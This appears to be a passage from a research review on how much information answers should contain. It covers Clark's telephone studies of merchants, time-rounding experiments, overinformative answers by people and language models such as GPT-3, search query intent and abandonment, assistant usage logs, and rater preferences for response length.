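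This argument has limits, because readers can safely skip only what they recognise as unnecessary, and people often ask because they can't tell which facts matter. Someone who wants to go today can see that Thursday's hours are irrelevant, but a patient reading twelve possible side effects may not know which to ignore. Additions can also still mislead readers who skim, since anyone who notices the pharmacist's remark about liver damage in print will wonder about it just as they would at the counter. And the first maxim applies to text as much as to talk, because readers can't recover a fact that the writer left out.

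How much an addition burdens readers of a written answer therefore depends less on its length than on its position and on whether readers can tell that they may stop before reaching it. Length matters more in speech. If the museum read its two-part reply aloud, a caller who wanted to go today would have to hear the whole week's hours or hang up. If the wait reduced the reply's value for that caller from 10 to 7, its expected value would drop from 9.3 to 6.9, below the 8.8 of "Yes, until six."

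## Experiments on how people judge what an asker wants

Theorists assume that people can work out what an asker wants and answer accordingly. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by asking strangers everyday questions and varying the wording, the stated reason for asking or the circumstances.

### Telephone calls to 950 merchants

For *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979), a friendly-sounding 23-year-old woman telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area, calling each one only once. She said "Hi", asked one question of the kind a customer might ask, wrote down the reply and said goodbye. The merchants were therefore replying at work to someone they took for a customer, which is hard to arrange in a laboratory.

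Many merchants told the caller more than she had literally asked. When she asked 30 shops "Do you close before seven tonight?", 84% gave the closing time, although a yes or no would have been enough. When she asked 100 liquor stores whether a fifth (about three-quarters of a litre) of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than $5 or, in other calls, $6, 77% gave the price.

Clark explains this by supposing that such a question can carry two meanings, a literal question and an indirect request for the information behind it. The merchant cannot be sure that the caller meant both. Let $q$ be the merchant's estimate of the chance that she seriously wants the yes or no, and $r$ the estimated chance that she wants the further information. In the version of the model that Clark prefers, the merchant says yes or no with probability $q$ and then adds the information with probability $r$. A merchant who skips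 the yes or no always gives the information, since silence isn't an option. The three possible replies then have these probabilities:

$$P(\text{yes or no alone}) = q(1-r), \qquad P(\text{both}) = qr, \qquad P(\text{information alone}) = 1-q.$$

The caller fails to get the information only when a merchant answers with a bare yes or no, so the share of merchants who give it is $1 - q(1-r)$. Clark used the replies to estimate $q$ and $r$ for each wording, and so could see which features of a question affected these values.

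In the calls most directly relevant to scope, the caller phoned 200 restaurants in and around Palo Alto and asked each of them one of four questions, with 50 restaurants per question. The questions were whether the restaurant accepted Master Charge cards (now Mastercard), American Express cards, "credit cards" or "any kinds of credit cards". If a restaurant accepted the card she had named, she then asked whether it took any others. The table covers the restaurants that could truthfully say yes. A reply such as "all major credit cards" counts as a list.

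| "Do you accept…" | Restaurants | "Yes" alone | "Yes" and a list | List alone | Total that listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Master Charge cards?" | 32 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| "American Express cards?" | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "credit cards?" | 45 | 44% | 38% | 16% | 54% |
| "any kinds of credit cards?" | 39 | 10% | 56% | 33% | 89% |
| "any other credit cards?" (follow-up) | 50 | 2% | 8% | 88% | 96% |

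All 52 restaurants in the top two rows also accepted other cards, but only two of them said so. Nearly nine in ten restaurants gave a list when asked about "any kinds of credit cards", compared with about half when asked about "credit cards".

Clark had predicted this order by working out what plan would lead a caller to choose each phrase. Five cards were in use locally, and restaurateurs and their customers knew roughly how common each one was. A caller who owns only a Master Charge card does best to name it, because a "yes" to "credit cards" wouldn't tell her whether the restaurant takes hers. If she owns all five, she can use any card the restaurant takes, so a "yes" to "credit cards" is enough. If she owns three, naming each one is tedious, especially if the restaurant takes none. Asking about "any kinds of credit cards" suggests that the kind matters to her and will probably get her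 a list. A restaurateur can work backwards from the phrase to the cards she owns, and from those to how much she needs to be told. The museum made the same kind of inference from "Are you open today?" in the earlier example.

The follow-up question fits the same account. A caller who has just learned that the restaurant takes her Master Charge card gains little from a second "yes", so if she asks about other cards, she presumably wants to know which ones it takes.

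Restaurateurs may have named kinds of card simply because "any kinds of credit cards" contains the word "kinds", without thinking about how the caller planned to pay. The table alone can't rule this out, because the wording and the implied plan change together. Three other details of the replies are harder to explain unless the restaurateurs did some reasoning about what the caller was trying to do.

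Restaurants volunteered information more often when the answer was no. Of the 48 restaurants that didn't take the card she named, 16 went on to say which cards they did take, or that they took none. The wording was the same as in the top two rows of the table, where 2 of 52 volunteered anything, but a customer whose card isn't accepted still needs another way to pay. When restaurants that took no cards heard one of the two general questions, 38% mentioned personal cheques, which the question hadn't brought up. None of the restaurants that could say yes mentioned cheques.

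Answers also depended on how many cards the restaurant accepted. Among restaurants asked one of the two general questions, every one that accepted a single card named it, while only 60% of those that accepted all five said so. A bare "yes" from a restaurant that takes only Visa would suggest that it takes the usual cards, misleading a customer who has only American Express. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, since "we accept all major credit cards" takes no longer to say than naming one card.

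Finally, a few restaurateurs corrected an assumption that the caller hadn't voiced. One told her that the restaurant accepted credit cards "but tonight we are closed".

### A stated reason

In the restaurant calls, the caller never said why she was asking. In a separate experiment, she called 100 liquor stores and asked each one, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" She first told half of them "I want to buy some bourbon" and the other half "I've got $5 to spend." Almost every store charged between $5.59 and $5.79, so the true answer was yes, which was all a caller with only $5 needed to know.

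This design was cleaner because the question stayed constant and only the reason varied, but the effect was smaller. The share of merchants who included a yes or no rose from 48% with the neutral opening to 66% when the caller had $5 to spend, a difference that is only just significant on a one-sided test. The caller's reason made little difference to how many merchants gave the price, with or without a yes or no, which was 68% after the neutral opening and 66% after she named her budget. The share who gave only the price fell from 48% to 32%. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* cites the experiment as a case where the asker's broader goal moved employees from giving the price towards saying yes or no, which is true of the price-only answers but not of the overall share who gave the price.

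Merchants may have thought that someone with $5 would like to know she was only 60 or 70 cents short, or they may have given the price out of habit when asked about it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and its evidence that a stated purpose changes the *amount* people say is weaker than later citations suggest.

Some additions to an answer have little to do with what the asker needs to know. Clark mentions a researcher who asked 61 students on a campus whether they could tell her the time, and 31 of them both said that they could and told her. When the caller asked 30 shops by telephone "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", none of them included the "yes". Clark attributes the difference mostly to politeness, which comes more readily face to face. "Yes, I can, it's six" is longer than "It's six" but carries no more information, so anyone comparing the answers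 by word count would mistake politeness for a difference in scope.

### Telling the time in the street

The merchants were deciding which facts to give. Van der Henst and colleagues studied a separate decision, how precisely to state a single fact, by asking people in France for the time. Many people round to the nearest five minutes, as relevance theory would predict. It is hard to show that they round for the hearer's benefit, because there are more mundane explanations.

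The experimenters didn't look at anyone's watch. They relied on the fact that, at a random moment, the exact time has a one-in-five chance of ending in a multiple of five. If nobody rounded, 20% of answers would be multiples of five, and if everybody did, all of them would be. The share of people who round is therefore

$$\text{rounders} = \frac{(\text{percentage of answers that are multiples of five}) - 20}{80}.$$

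If 65.8% of answers are multiples of five, for example, the formula gives $45.8/80$, or 57%.

| What varied | Answers | Multiples of five | Rounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue watch | 49 | 98% | 97% |
| Digital watch | 38 | 65.8% | 57% |
| Plain request | 44 | 95.5% | 94% |
| "My watch is going wrong" | 42 | 59.5% | 49% |
| 16 to 30 minutes before an appointment | 40 | 97.5% | 97% |
| 0 to 14 minutes before an appointment | 59 | 79.7% | 75% |

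People don't round the time only to save themselves effort. On a watch face marked only at the fives, "ten past" is easier to read than "eight minutes past", but a digital watch already displays the exact time, so rounding takes an extra step. The experimenters therefore approached male science students in Paris, many of whom wore digital watches. More than half of the students with digital watches rounded, which saving effort can't explain. The share was 40 percentage points higher among those with analogue watches, so saving effort evidently plays a part too.

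People may also round the time out of caution, because they doubt that their watch is right to the minute. In a shopping centre in Lille, the experimenter asked people with analogue watches for the time, in some cases while holding a watch and explaining that it was going wrong. This explanation reduced the share of people who rounded from 94% to 49%, although it didn't make their own watches any more reliable. So about 45% of people had been rounding for some reason other than caution or laziness, and stopped when the asker clearly needed the exact minute. The 49% who still rounded left out something the asker needed, because you can't set a watch properly by "ten past three" if the time is 3:08.

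In Lille, however, the experimenter had practically told people what he needed, so they may have been doing him a deliberate favour rather than following a general habit of considering what a hearer can use. In the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, the experimenters mentioned only that they had an appointment at a certain time, and left people to work out whether precision mattered. Rounding 3:08 to 3:10 changes the time left before a 3:30 appointment from 22 minutes to 20, while rounding 3:28 to 3:30 changes it from two minutes to none. When the appointment was more than a quarter of an hour away, 97% of people rounded, compared with 75% when it was closer. The watches were all analogue, so giving the exact minute took extra effort, and a quarter of the people asked close to the appointment made that effort after only a hint that precision mattered.

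When the asker explained his need, half of people gave the exact time, but only about a quarter did when they had to infer the need. People can pick up an unstated need within seconds, but many will miss it or not bother, which is a reason for an asker to state the purpose whenever it isn't obvious.

In *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, Gibbs and Bryant (2008) ran four more experiments on real-life answers to questions about the time. They looked at pauses and words such as "uh", "um" and "almost", as well as the numbers. People again often rounded. Gibbs and Bryant argue that the hesitations are useful because they help the listener see, for instance, that a rounded answer is good enough. Hesitations may also just mean that the speaker is still reading the watch. Clark similarly treats "uh" as a sign that the speaker has heard the question and needs a moment.

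Who is asking can also change how precise an answer is. *Situating language register across the ages, languages, modalities, and cultural aspects* describes an online experiment in German in which participants imagined witnessing a car accident and reported when it happened, at a police station or at a party. Each participant answered only once, so nobody could compare the two settings and guess the purpose of the study. Participants in the party setting rounded the time more, as the researchers had expected.

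In a 2025 experiment by Solt and colleagues, which *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a benchmark, a character called Jamie reports a cost either to an insurance agent or to a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle. Giving an approximate figure harmed people's impression of Jamie more when the listener was the insurance agent, and the social benefit of approximating was clearest with the friend. People therefore penalise the same wording differently depending on what the asker needs the figure for, broadly as the theories predict. However, these are judgments of the speaker's character, and a speaker can make a good impression without giving the figure the asker wanted.

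### Iced tea and its alternatives

*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) also studied which facts people add, this time with written scenes. Participants recruited online in Britain and the United States read a short scene and typed what they would reply. The requested item was never available, so the literal answer was always "no". Each of the 30 scenes offered a best alternative, a similar but less suitable one and an irrelevant one. In the iced tea example described earlier, these were the iced coffee, the soda and the Chardonnay.

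The experiment signed up 162 people. About 52% of replies offered only the best alternative, 20% offered nothing beyond the "no", 18% mentioned the less suitable option, with or without the best one, and 10% listed everything. Hardly anyone suggested only the Chardonnay. A test of assistants that accepted only the most common reply would fail nearly half of the replies that people give.

In this design, people could choose what to mention by similarity alone. Iced coffee resembles iced tea, so a person might mention it without considering what the customer wants. A further experiment, with 130 participants, was meant to separate similarity from reasoning about goals. Each of its 12 scenes came in two versions, with the same request and available items but different circumstances. In an invented example, a guest asks "Do you have a candle?" and the host has a torch, some sparklers, a scented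 wax melt and a tea towel. The host should mention the torch during a power cut and the sparklers if there is a birthday cake on the table. The wax melt is the most like a candle but is no use in either case.

People changed what they offered when the circumstances changed. The item that suited one version of a scene came up much more often in that version than in the other, and only 10% of replies offered just the item that most resembled the request. This is better evidence than the restaurant calls that people reason about purpose, because here the asker's words did not reveal it. Unlike in the bourbon experiment, the content of the replies changed, not just their form. Even so, only a third of replies offered the best item and nothing else. Another third mentioned an item better suited to the other version, or a mix of the reasonable options.

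Tsvilodub and colleagues later asked 50 other people to explain why a character in such a scene had mentioned one item over the rest. They referred to what the asker wanted or intended in 43% of the explanations, to features that mattered for that goal, such as being cold and non-alcoholic, in 20%, and only to a general similarity between the items in 21%. Explanations given after the fact may not describe how anyone arrived at a reply, and the researchers call this mild support. A separate group of 35 people, who saw only the scene and the question, had to suggest three goals the asker might have. Only 35% of their suggestions were about getting the requested item. Another 42% were more specific to the situation, such as getting the item for a friend, and 17% were about finding out what was available.

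### Language models given the same scenes

The 2023 experimenters also gave their scenes to language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. The results are dated, since the version they used is from 2022, but they are an early measurement of how excessive a model's replies are by a human standard. The table shows the replies from the experiment with changed circumstances. In the column headed "one example", the prompt began with a different scene and a sample reply that offered only the best item. In the last column, the prompt included an explanation of why that item was best, but no sample reply.

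| Type of reply | People | GPT-3, no example | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best item only | 33% | 6% | 54% | 28% |
| Item that most resembles the request | 10% | 9% | 18% | 4% |
| Other suitable items or a mixture | 33% | 31% | 15% | 21% |
| Irrelevant item | 0% | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| All items | 3% | 42% | 0% | 39% |
| Bare "no" | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 13% | 12% | 5% | 4% |

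Without an example or explanation, GPT-3 listed everything in 42% of its replies, compared with 3% for people. A single example reduced this to zero, and GPT-3 then chose the best item alone more often than people had. Explaining the reasoning without giving a sample reply barely reduced how often GPT-3 listed everything. GPT-3 could apparently often identify which item suited the asker, but needed an example of how much to say.

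The comparison is not quite fair to either side. The experimenters had disabled copying and pasting, so people had to make the effort of typing every item they mentioned, while models did not. As Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest, some of the gap between 3% and 42% may therefore reflect that effort rather than better judgment. On the other hand, the models always saw the best item first in the list, whereas people saw the items in random order.

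The complete absence of bare refusals was also specific to the version of GPT-3 tested. In the iced tea experiment, an earlier version gave a bare "no" in up to half of its replies, depending on the prompt. Two releases of the same model, a few months apart, could thus differ from the human pattern in opposite directions, so it is risky to describe excess as inherent to language models.

In 2025, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the formal model of Hawkins and colleagues, in which a respondent infers the decision problem behind a question, and replaced its parts one at a time with calls to the language model GPT-4o-mini. In some versions, GPT-4o-mini only rated how useful each item would be or judged whether a reply was true. In the fullest version, it also proposed the asker's possible goals, the questions the asker might have asked and the replies a respondent might give, while ordinary code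 calculated the probabilities. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer directly after reading one worked example that explained the reasoning in words.

They scored each version by how closely its mix of replies matched people's in the iced tea scenes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\Delta = \text{JSD}(\text{even spread}, \text{people}) - \text{JSD}(\text{model}, \text{people}).$$

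The even spread gives each type of reply the same share, and its divergence from people's replies was 0.154. A model that matched people's replies perfectly would therefore score 0.154, and one that did no better than the even spread would score zero.

The fullest version matched people about as well as the original hand-specified formal model, and perhaps slightly better. GPT-4o-mini with the single worked example did worse. Dividing the task into steps seems to help, although the researchers point out that the divided versions also make many more calls to the language model and may benefit just from the extra computation. The weak point was judging whether a reply was true. Versions that relied on GPT-4o-mini to check a fixed list of replies mentioned irrelevant items too often. GPT-4o-mini also proposed a narrow range of replies. When asked for fewer than ten, it was unlikely to include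 either the bare "no" or the full list, so the researchers added both by hand. Otherwise the system could not have chosen these two extremes of scope when they were right.

The same work includes results for Qwen-2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in three sizes and with four kinds of prompt. Without the formal model, 11 of the 12 combinations of size and prompt were further from people's replies than the even spread was, and the twelfth was about level with it. The largest model also tended to list everything more often on its own than inside the formal model.

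GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5 both date from 2024 and appear to be the newest models with published results on these scenes. A follow-up paper, *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026), applied the approach to three other tasks, such as describing one object so that a listener can pick it out from several. Language models were again good at proposing alternatives, and as judges they did better with intuitive assessments than with formal ones. None of the three tasks involves deciding how much to say in answer to a question, so it is still unknown how current assistants would reply to the iced tea customer, though this would be easy to test.

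### From one sentence to a page

The exchanges in all these experiments last a few seconds, the asker has one of a handful of possible goals, and the answer fits in a sentence. The bar has three drinks, so a reply can mention any of $2^3 = 8$ combinations, including none. When someone asks an assistant how a mortgage works, a reasonable answer might include any selection from 20 facts, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, even ignoring the order of the facts and how precisely each is stated. People may handle that choice with the same kind of reasoning, but these experiments give no evidence either way. They also provide little evidence about requests that serve several purposes at once, or whose purpose becomes clear only after a few turns.

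Most of the askers in these experiments didn't need the information they asked for. Clark's caller was not going out to dinner, so we can't tell whether the 44% of restaurants that answered her question about credit cards with only "yes" told her too little. The researchers recorded what people chose to say, which depends on both what they thought the asker wanted and how much effort they were willing to make. People who rounded the time for a man with a faulty watch may have understood that he needed the exact time but not made the effort to give it.

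According to the theory in *How Interviewees Determine What Interviewers Want to Know*, a specific question leads interviewees to concentrate on particular details, while a vague one leads them to consider a broader range. In *How intelligence interviewees mentally identify relevant information*, participants played informants who had discovered things about a criminal gang. In one experiment they stated what they thought the interviewer wanted to know, and in another they gave their actual replies. A similar pair of experiments with ordinary questions could show whether people give too little information because they misread the asker or because they don't make the effort.

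The short format also hides the consequences of a wrong guess. When a restaurateur said only "yes" to "Do you accept credit cards?", Clark's caller asked which ones and got her answer a moment later. She could do that because she knew what was missing, but she would not have thought to ask whether the restaurant was open that night.

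## What search and chat logs show about intent

Unlike Clark's telephone caller, most people who type a query into a search engine want the answer, but they rarely say what they want it for. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search systems, try to infer the goal behind a query, called the *query intent*, from the words people typed, the results they clicked and what they typed next.

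If someone searches for "american airlines" and clicks the airline's home page, they were probably trying to reach that site. If someone searches for "boiling point water", clicks nothing and then types "boiling point water 3600 m", the first results probably gave figures for sea level. Researchers call the second query a *reformulation*, and it often includes a detail the first one left out. Both interpretations are guesses, since people also click by mistake or become curious about something else.

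### Classes of query intent

The best-known classes of search query come from Andrei Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002). A searcher makes a *navigational* query to reach a particular site, an *informational* query to find information they expect to be on one or more pages, and a *transactional* query to find a site where they can do something, such as shop or download a file.

Broder used two methods to estimate how common each class was on AltaVista, an early search engine. In 2001, random users saw a pop-up survey about what they were trying to do. About 10% responded, giving 3,190 usable replies. Broder also labelled 400 queries from the log by hand, and counted a query as informational if it seemed neither navigational nor transactional.

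Rose and Levinson revised the scheme in 2004. They replaced the transactional class with a broader one for people who want to obtain a resource, and divided informational queries into finer types, such as single-answer questions, open-ended questions, requests for advice and requests for a list. They labelled 1,500 AltaVista queries by hand. In *Improving Search Results Quality by Customizing Summary Lengths*, Kaisser, Hearst and Lowe (2008) report that for 500 of these the labeller could also see the searcher's clicks, and that this didn't change the proportions in each class. They consider this weak evidence that clicks add little, because nobody labelled the same queries with and without them.

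A few years later, Jansen, Booth and Spink, in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used software to label more than 1.5 million queries. The software's labels matched hand labels 74% of the time.

| How researchers obtained the labels | Informational | Navigational | Transactional or resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 3,190 users | 39% (estimate) | 24.5% | 36% (estimate) |
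| 400 queries labelled by hand | 48% | 20% | 30% |
| 1,500 queries labelled by hand | about 60% | about 13% | about 25% |
| 1.5 million queries labelled by software | over 80% | about 10% | about 10% |

The informational share doubles from the top row to the bottom. Some of the increase may reflect real differences between users and years, but the method clearly matters too. The survey was optional, and queries with sexual content made up under 1% of its replies but about 12% of the log. Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

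### From the class to the size of the answer

A navigational query calls for a very small answer because usually only one result is right, and extra text can slow people down. Kaisser and colleagues describe an experiment by Cutrell and Guan in which 22 people used search results with summaries of different lengths. On informational tasks, such as finding out when the Titanic sailed, people were 24 seconds faster on average with the longest summaries. On navigational tasks they were 10 seconds slower, apparently because the extra text drew their eyes away from the web address.

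Transactional queries call for an action or a file, so the amount of text matters less. The informational class is the least helpful guide to scope because it includes both "Scoville heat units", which a sentence or two could cover, and very broad queries such as "cars". Rose and Levinson's finer types are more useful, since a question with a single answer needs less text than a request for advice, and a list has to be long enough to choose from.

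Kaisser and colleagues tested whether people can judge the right length for an answer from the query alone. For each of 12,790 queries, three paid judges chose the best length from six options, including a phrase, a sentence, one or more paragraphs, a whole article and a list. All three agreed on 18.5% of the queries, two agreed on 56.4%, and all three differed on 25.2%. Judges choosing at random would all agree about 3% of the time and all differ 56% of the time, so the queries did contain information about length, but often not enough for all three judges to agree.

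The researchers then tested some of the clearest predictions, where all three judges had agreed on both the length and the type of answer. They found correct Wikipedia passages for 146 of these queries and cut each passage to five lengths. Other judges rated these answers from 0 to 10. When the first judges had predicted a phrase, each step up in length (from phrase to sentence, for example) lowered the rating by about 0.85 points. When they had predicted an article, each step up raised it by about 0.86. Answers one step away from the predicted length were rated only slightly lower.

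This is good evidence that wording can indicate scope, but only for clear queries. The judges agreed on both length and type for 1,099 queries, or 9% of the total. The queries were unusually long, averaging 5.8 words when a typical web search had fewer than three. The people rating the answers had not asked the questions, so they were judging what someone else would want.

### When a searcher clicks nothing

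Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that a searcher who clicks on nothing may have read the answer on the results page and left satisfied, which they called *good abandonment*. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate at the top of the page has no reason to click on anything. Search companies had long treated a query with no click as a failure.

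They sampled abandoned queries from Google's logs in autumn 2008, meaning queries that the user had not followed with a click or another query within 24 hours. The sample had 400 queries from phones and 400 from computers in each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each in China. For each query, the researchers judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's likely need. The table gives the share for which they answered "yes" or "maybe".

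| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume a perfect results page. When the researchers looked at the pages Google actually returned, they judged that on average 70% of these phone queries and 56% of the computer queries had clearly or possibly received an answer. That is roughly a third of all abandoned searches on phones and a seventh on computers. The unanswered queries include "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for which the page could have given a figure but didn't.

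Phone users may have had simpler needs, or may have settled for less because pages were slow to load. The Chinese data show how hard it is to tell which. Searches for local addresses and phone numbers were the largest group of potentially good abandonments on computers in China, but made up less than 3% of those on phones. Google answered many of these searches poorly, and Li and colleagues suspect that phone users had stopped making them. If so, a need can disappear from the log because the search engine failed to meet it earlier.

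A searcher who does nothing further may therefore be satisfied, may have given up, or may have been interrupted. More detailed records help. Later researchers used swipes and other touch gestures to identify good abandonment on phones with 75% accuracy. But such records don't remove the problem, because the traveller who reads "At 23:14" and never learns about the replacement bus behaves exactly like someone who got a complete answer.

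### The bare answer or a paragraph around it

Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003), in *What Makes a Good Answer?*, asked people directly how much text they wanted. They gave 32 students a question-answering system that was always right, because the researchers had prepared its answers from an encyclopedia. The system could show the exact answer alone or with the sentence, paragraph or whole document it came from. When it showed a paragraph or document, it highlighted the sentence that contained the answer.

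Of the participants, 53% preferred the paragraph, 23% the document and 20% the sentence. Only one person chose the exact answer alone. Many found that a sentence added almost nothing to the exact answer, since "he was born on March 14, 1879" is little better than the date.

The students used the extra text for two purposes, one of which was to check the answer. In the first part of the study, they started with the exact answer and could ask for more text before accepting or rejecting it. They asked for less text when the researchers had labelled the source as trustworthy, but many still wanted to read some of the text around the answer.

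The other purpose was to answer related questions. In the second part, some tasks had one question and others had several on the same topic, such as Marilyn Monroe's real name and her dates of birth and death. On tasks with several questions, people who saw whole documents asked fewer than half as many questions as those who saw only exact answers, but they didn't finish significantly faster.

Most participants chose a short answer followed by a paragraph they could skip, though the result is sometimes taken to mean that people want long answers. The museum's two-part reply has the same form. The participants were computer science students researching questions that the experimenters had picked for their obscurity, so they had more reason than usual to check the answers. Someone asking about tonight's weather may not need the extra paragraph.

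TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, was moving in the opposite direction at the time. Its earlier tests accepted paragraph-length answers, but by 2002 it accepted only exact ones. Evaluators have since scored longer answers by counting *nuggets*, the separate pieces of information that an assessor thinks belong in a good answer.

### What people ask assistants for

People give assistants jobs they would never have given a search engine. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, found that people sought practical guidance, information or help with writing in nearly 80% of a large sample of consumer conversations.

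The study also classifies messages by what the user wants from the assistant. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that 49% of messages are "Asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% are "Doing" (requesting something the user can put to use, such as a draft or some code) and 11% are "Expressing" (personal reflection and play). Doing is more common at work, where it makes up 56% of messages, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University.

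These classes are even less useful than Broder's for judging scope. Asking includes both "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and "Should I leave my job?", and Doing includes both correcting a comma and drafting a business plan. But the split does show how often the assistant has to decide how much to produce or change, as well as how much to say.

In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) offer finer classes, sorting requests into 57 types after reading 1,193 public conversations. The types include direct questions of fact and requests for explanations, examples and summaries, and many of them suggest how long an answer should be. The researchers argue against simply reusing search classes because those were designed for keyword queries and leave out much of what people do in a conversation, such as supplying background, assigning the assistant a role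 or correcting its last reply.

According to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), Broder's three-way split doesn't sort requests to AI systems cleanly. The paper cites an analysis of 24,069 conversations with assistants that can search the web. Factual lookup accounted for only 19.3% of prompts, and many prompts needed a second label because they had more than one purpose. For example, a tenant might paste in a lease, ask whether the landlord can keep the deposit and request a letter of objection. That message needs a short legal answer, some explanation and a complete letter, so no single label could indicate the right length for the whole reply.

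The search classes therefore apply only partly to assistants, but assistants also need them less, because people often state their purpose in longer requests. An assistant can learn far more about what to include from the tenant's message than a search engine could from "deposit law".

Many requests are still short. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), a study of an assistant on a Chinese travel platform, the median message was eight characters long, the median reply was 1,145 characters and the median session contained a single request. Eight Chinese characters may be only four or five words. The replies weren't necessarily too long, since a short request such as "three days in Chengdu" can call for a long plan. Users who left after one reply may have been satisfied or may have gone back to the ordinary search box, so the number of requests doesn't show whether the replies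 were good.

### Follow-up requests

When people do reply, they often say what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the messages that users sent in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Opening requests made up 27% of messages, and new requests later in the conversation made up 40%. Users tried again with some feedback in 27% of messages and without any in 5%. Only about 1% were praise. More than two in five messages after the opening request were repeat attempts, so the logs contain many more signs of dissatisfaction than of satisfaction.

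The usual feedback categories don't show how many of these people wanted more and how many wanted less. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses four kinds of negative feedback from earlier work. The user can rephrase the request, point out an error, point out an error and correct it, or ask for missing information. The last is a direct sign of omission, but there is no category for excess, so "that's too long" would have to count as a complaint about an error. Anyone who used these counts to decide whether an assistant says too much or too little would probably conclude that it says too little.

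Students ask ChatGPT both to expand text and to cut it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) has one category for follow-ups that ask for a reply to be explained again, simplified, expanded or recast, such as "can you elaborate more on 2" and "write that in simpler words". The first asks for more detail, while the second could lead to a longer or a shorter reply. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) puts a student's request to cut about 300 words from an essay in a category for users who correct a misunderstanding. A count of either category would mix requests that call for opposite changes.

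People also have less reason to complain about excess than about missing information, because they can skip unneeded paragraphs but have to write again to get what is missing. The ratio of requests for "more" to requests for "less" in a log would therefore understate excess even if the categories were perfect.

A drop in follow-ups can be misleading too. In the user study reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants wrote follow-up requests in 54% of trials when the assistant answered straight away, and in 40% when it asked a clarifying question first. When a response contained an error, participants reported it 38% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second. With 180 such responses in each group, that difference could be chance. Even in the first group, participants said afterwards that they had noticed the error in half of these responses, so some had noticed it without reporting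 it.

### The labeller's guess

Every share in these studies depends on a person or program deciding what a user meant. Shelby and colleagues label only the action they can observe, because the same request can come from very different motives. In the ChatGPT study, the researchers protected privacy by using automated tools and reading no messages themselves. Thoughtful Technologist notes, in a commentary also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, that the researchers checked these tools against human labels on 149 conversations, and that the human labellers often disagreed. With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is tiny, but a larger sample doesn't correct mistakes about what users meant.

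An assistant's log also omits what the user read before asking. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) compares assistant use with the surrounding web activity and finds that people tend to use assistants after other browsing, but search engines before it. Someone who asks "what about fixed rates?" after reading three articles on mortgages needs a different answer from a beginner, but the log contains only the question.

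Li and colleagues came across the same problem in their own searches. One of them was watching a basketball game involving a team called IUPUI, searched for "iupui" on a phone, read the university's full name on the results page and put the phone away. They would have labelled the query navigational and counted its abandonment as a failure. They recommend a large diary study, in which searchers record what they were looking for at the time. That would catch cases like this one, but not needs that searchers don't know they have.

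## What raters and readers reward

People's ratings of several answers to the same request are more direct evidence of quality than logs, which rarely show whether an answer was good. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries scored 29,347 responses from 21 models.

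Participants first completed a questionnaire rating the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, which did not mention length. They then held several conversations. In each, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100. Of the 12 text features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with the scores.

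### Comparing responses to one prompt

Simply comparing the scores of long and short responses would be misleading, since some people score everything generously and some requests attract both longer responses and higher scores. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using a *fixed-effects* model:

$$\text{score}(r) = a_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_f w_f\, z_f(r) + b_{\text{model}} + d_{\text{position}} + \text{error}.$$

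Here $r$ is one response. The constant $a$ varies by conversation and captures everything that a conversation's responses share, including the request and the rater. Each $z_f(r)$ is a feature of the response, such as its length, and $w_f$ is the weight on that feature. The constants $b$ and $d$ account for which model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen, and the error is whatever remains.

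Because of $a$, only differences within a conversation count. If a generous rater gives two responses 90 and 80, and a strict rater gives them 40 and 30, both contribute a difference of 10 points. The constant for each model keeps length from looking valuable just because a wordy model is good on average.

The table shows how the score changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation, a typical difference between responses in the same conversation.

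| Feature | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The effect is modest because the scores in a typical conversation spanned 52 points. In later turns, participants compared two responses from the same model and still favoured longer ones, by 1.84 points per standard deviation.

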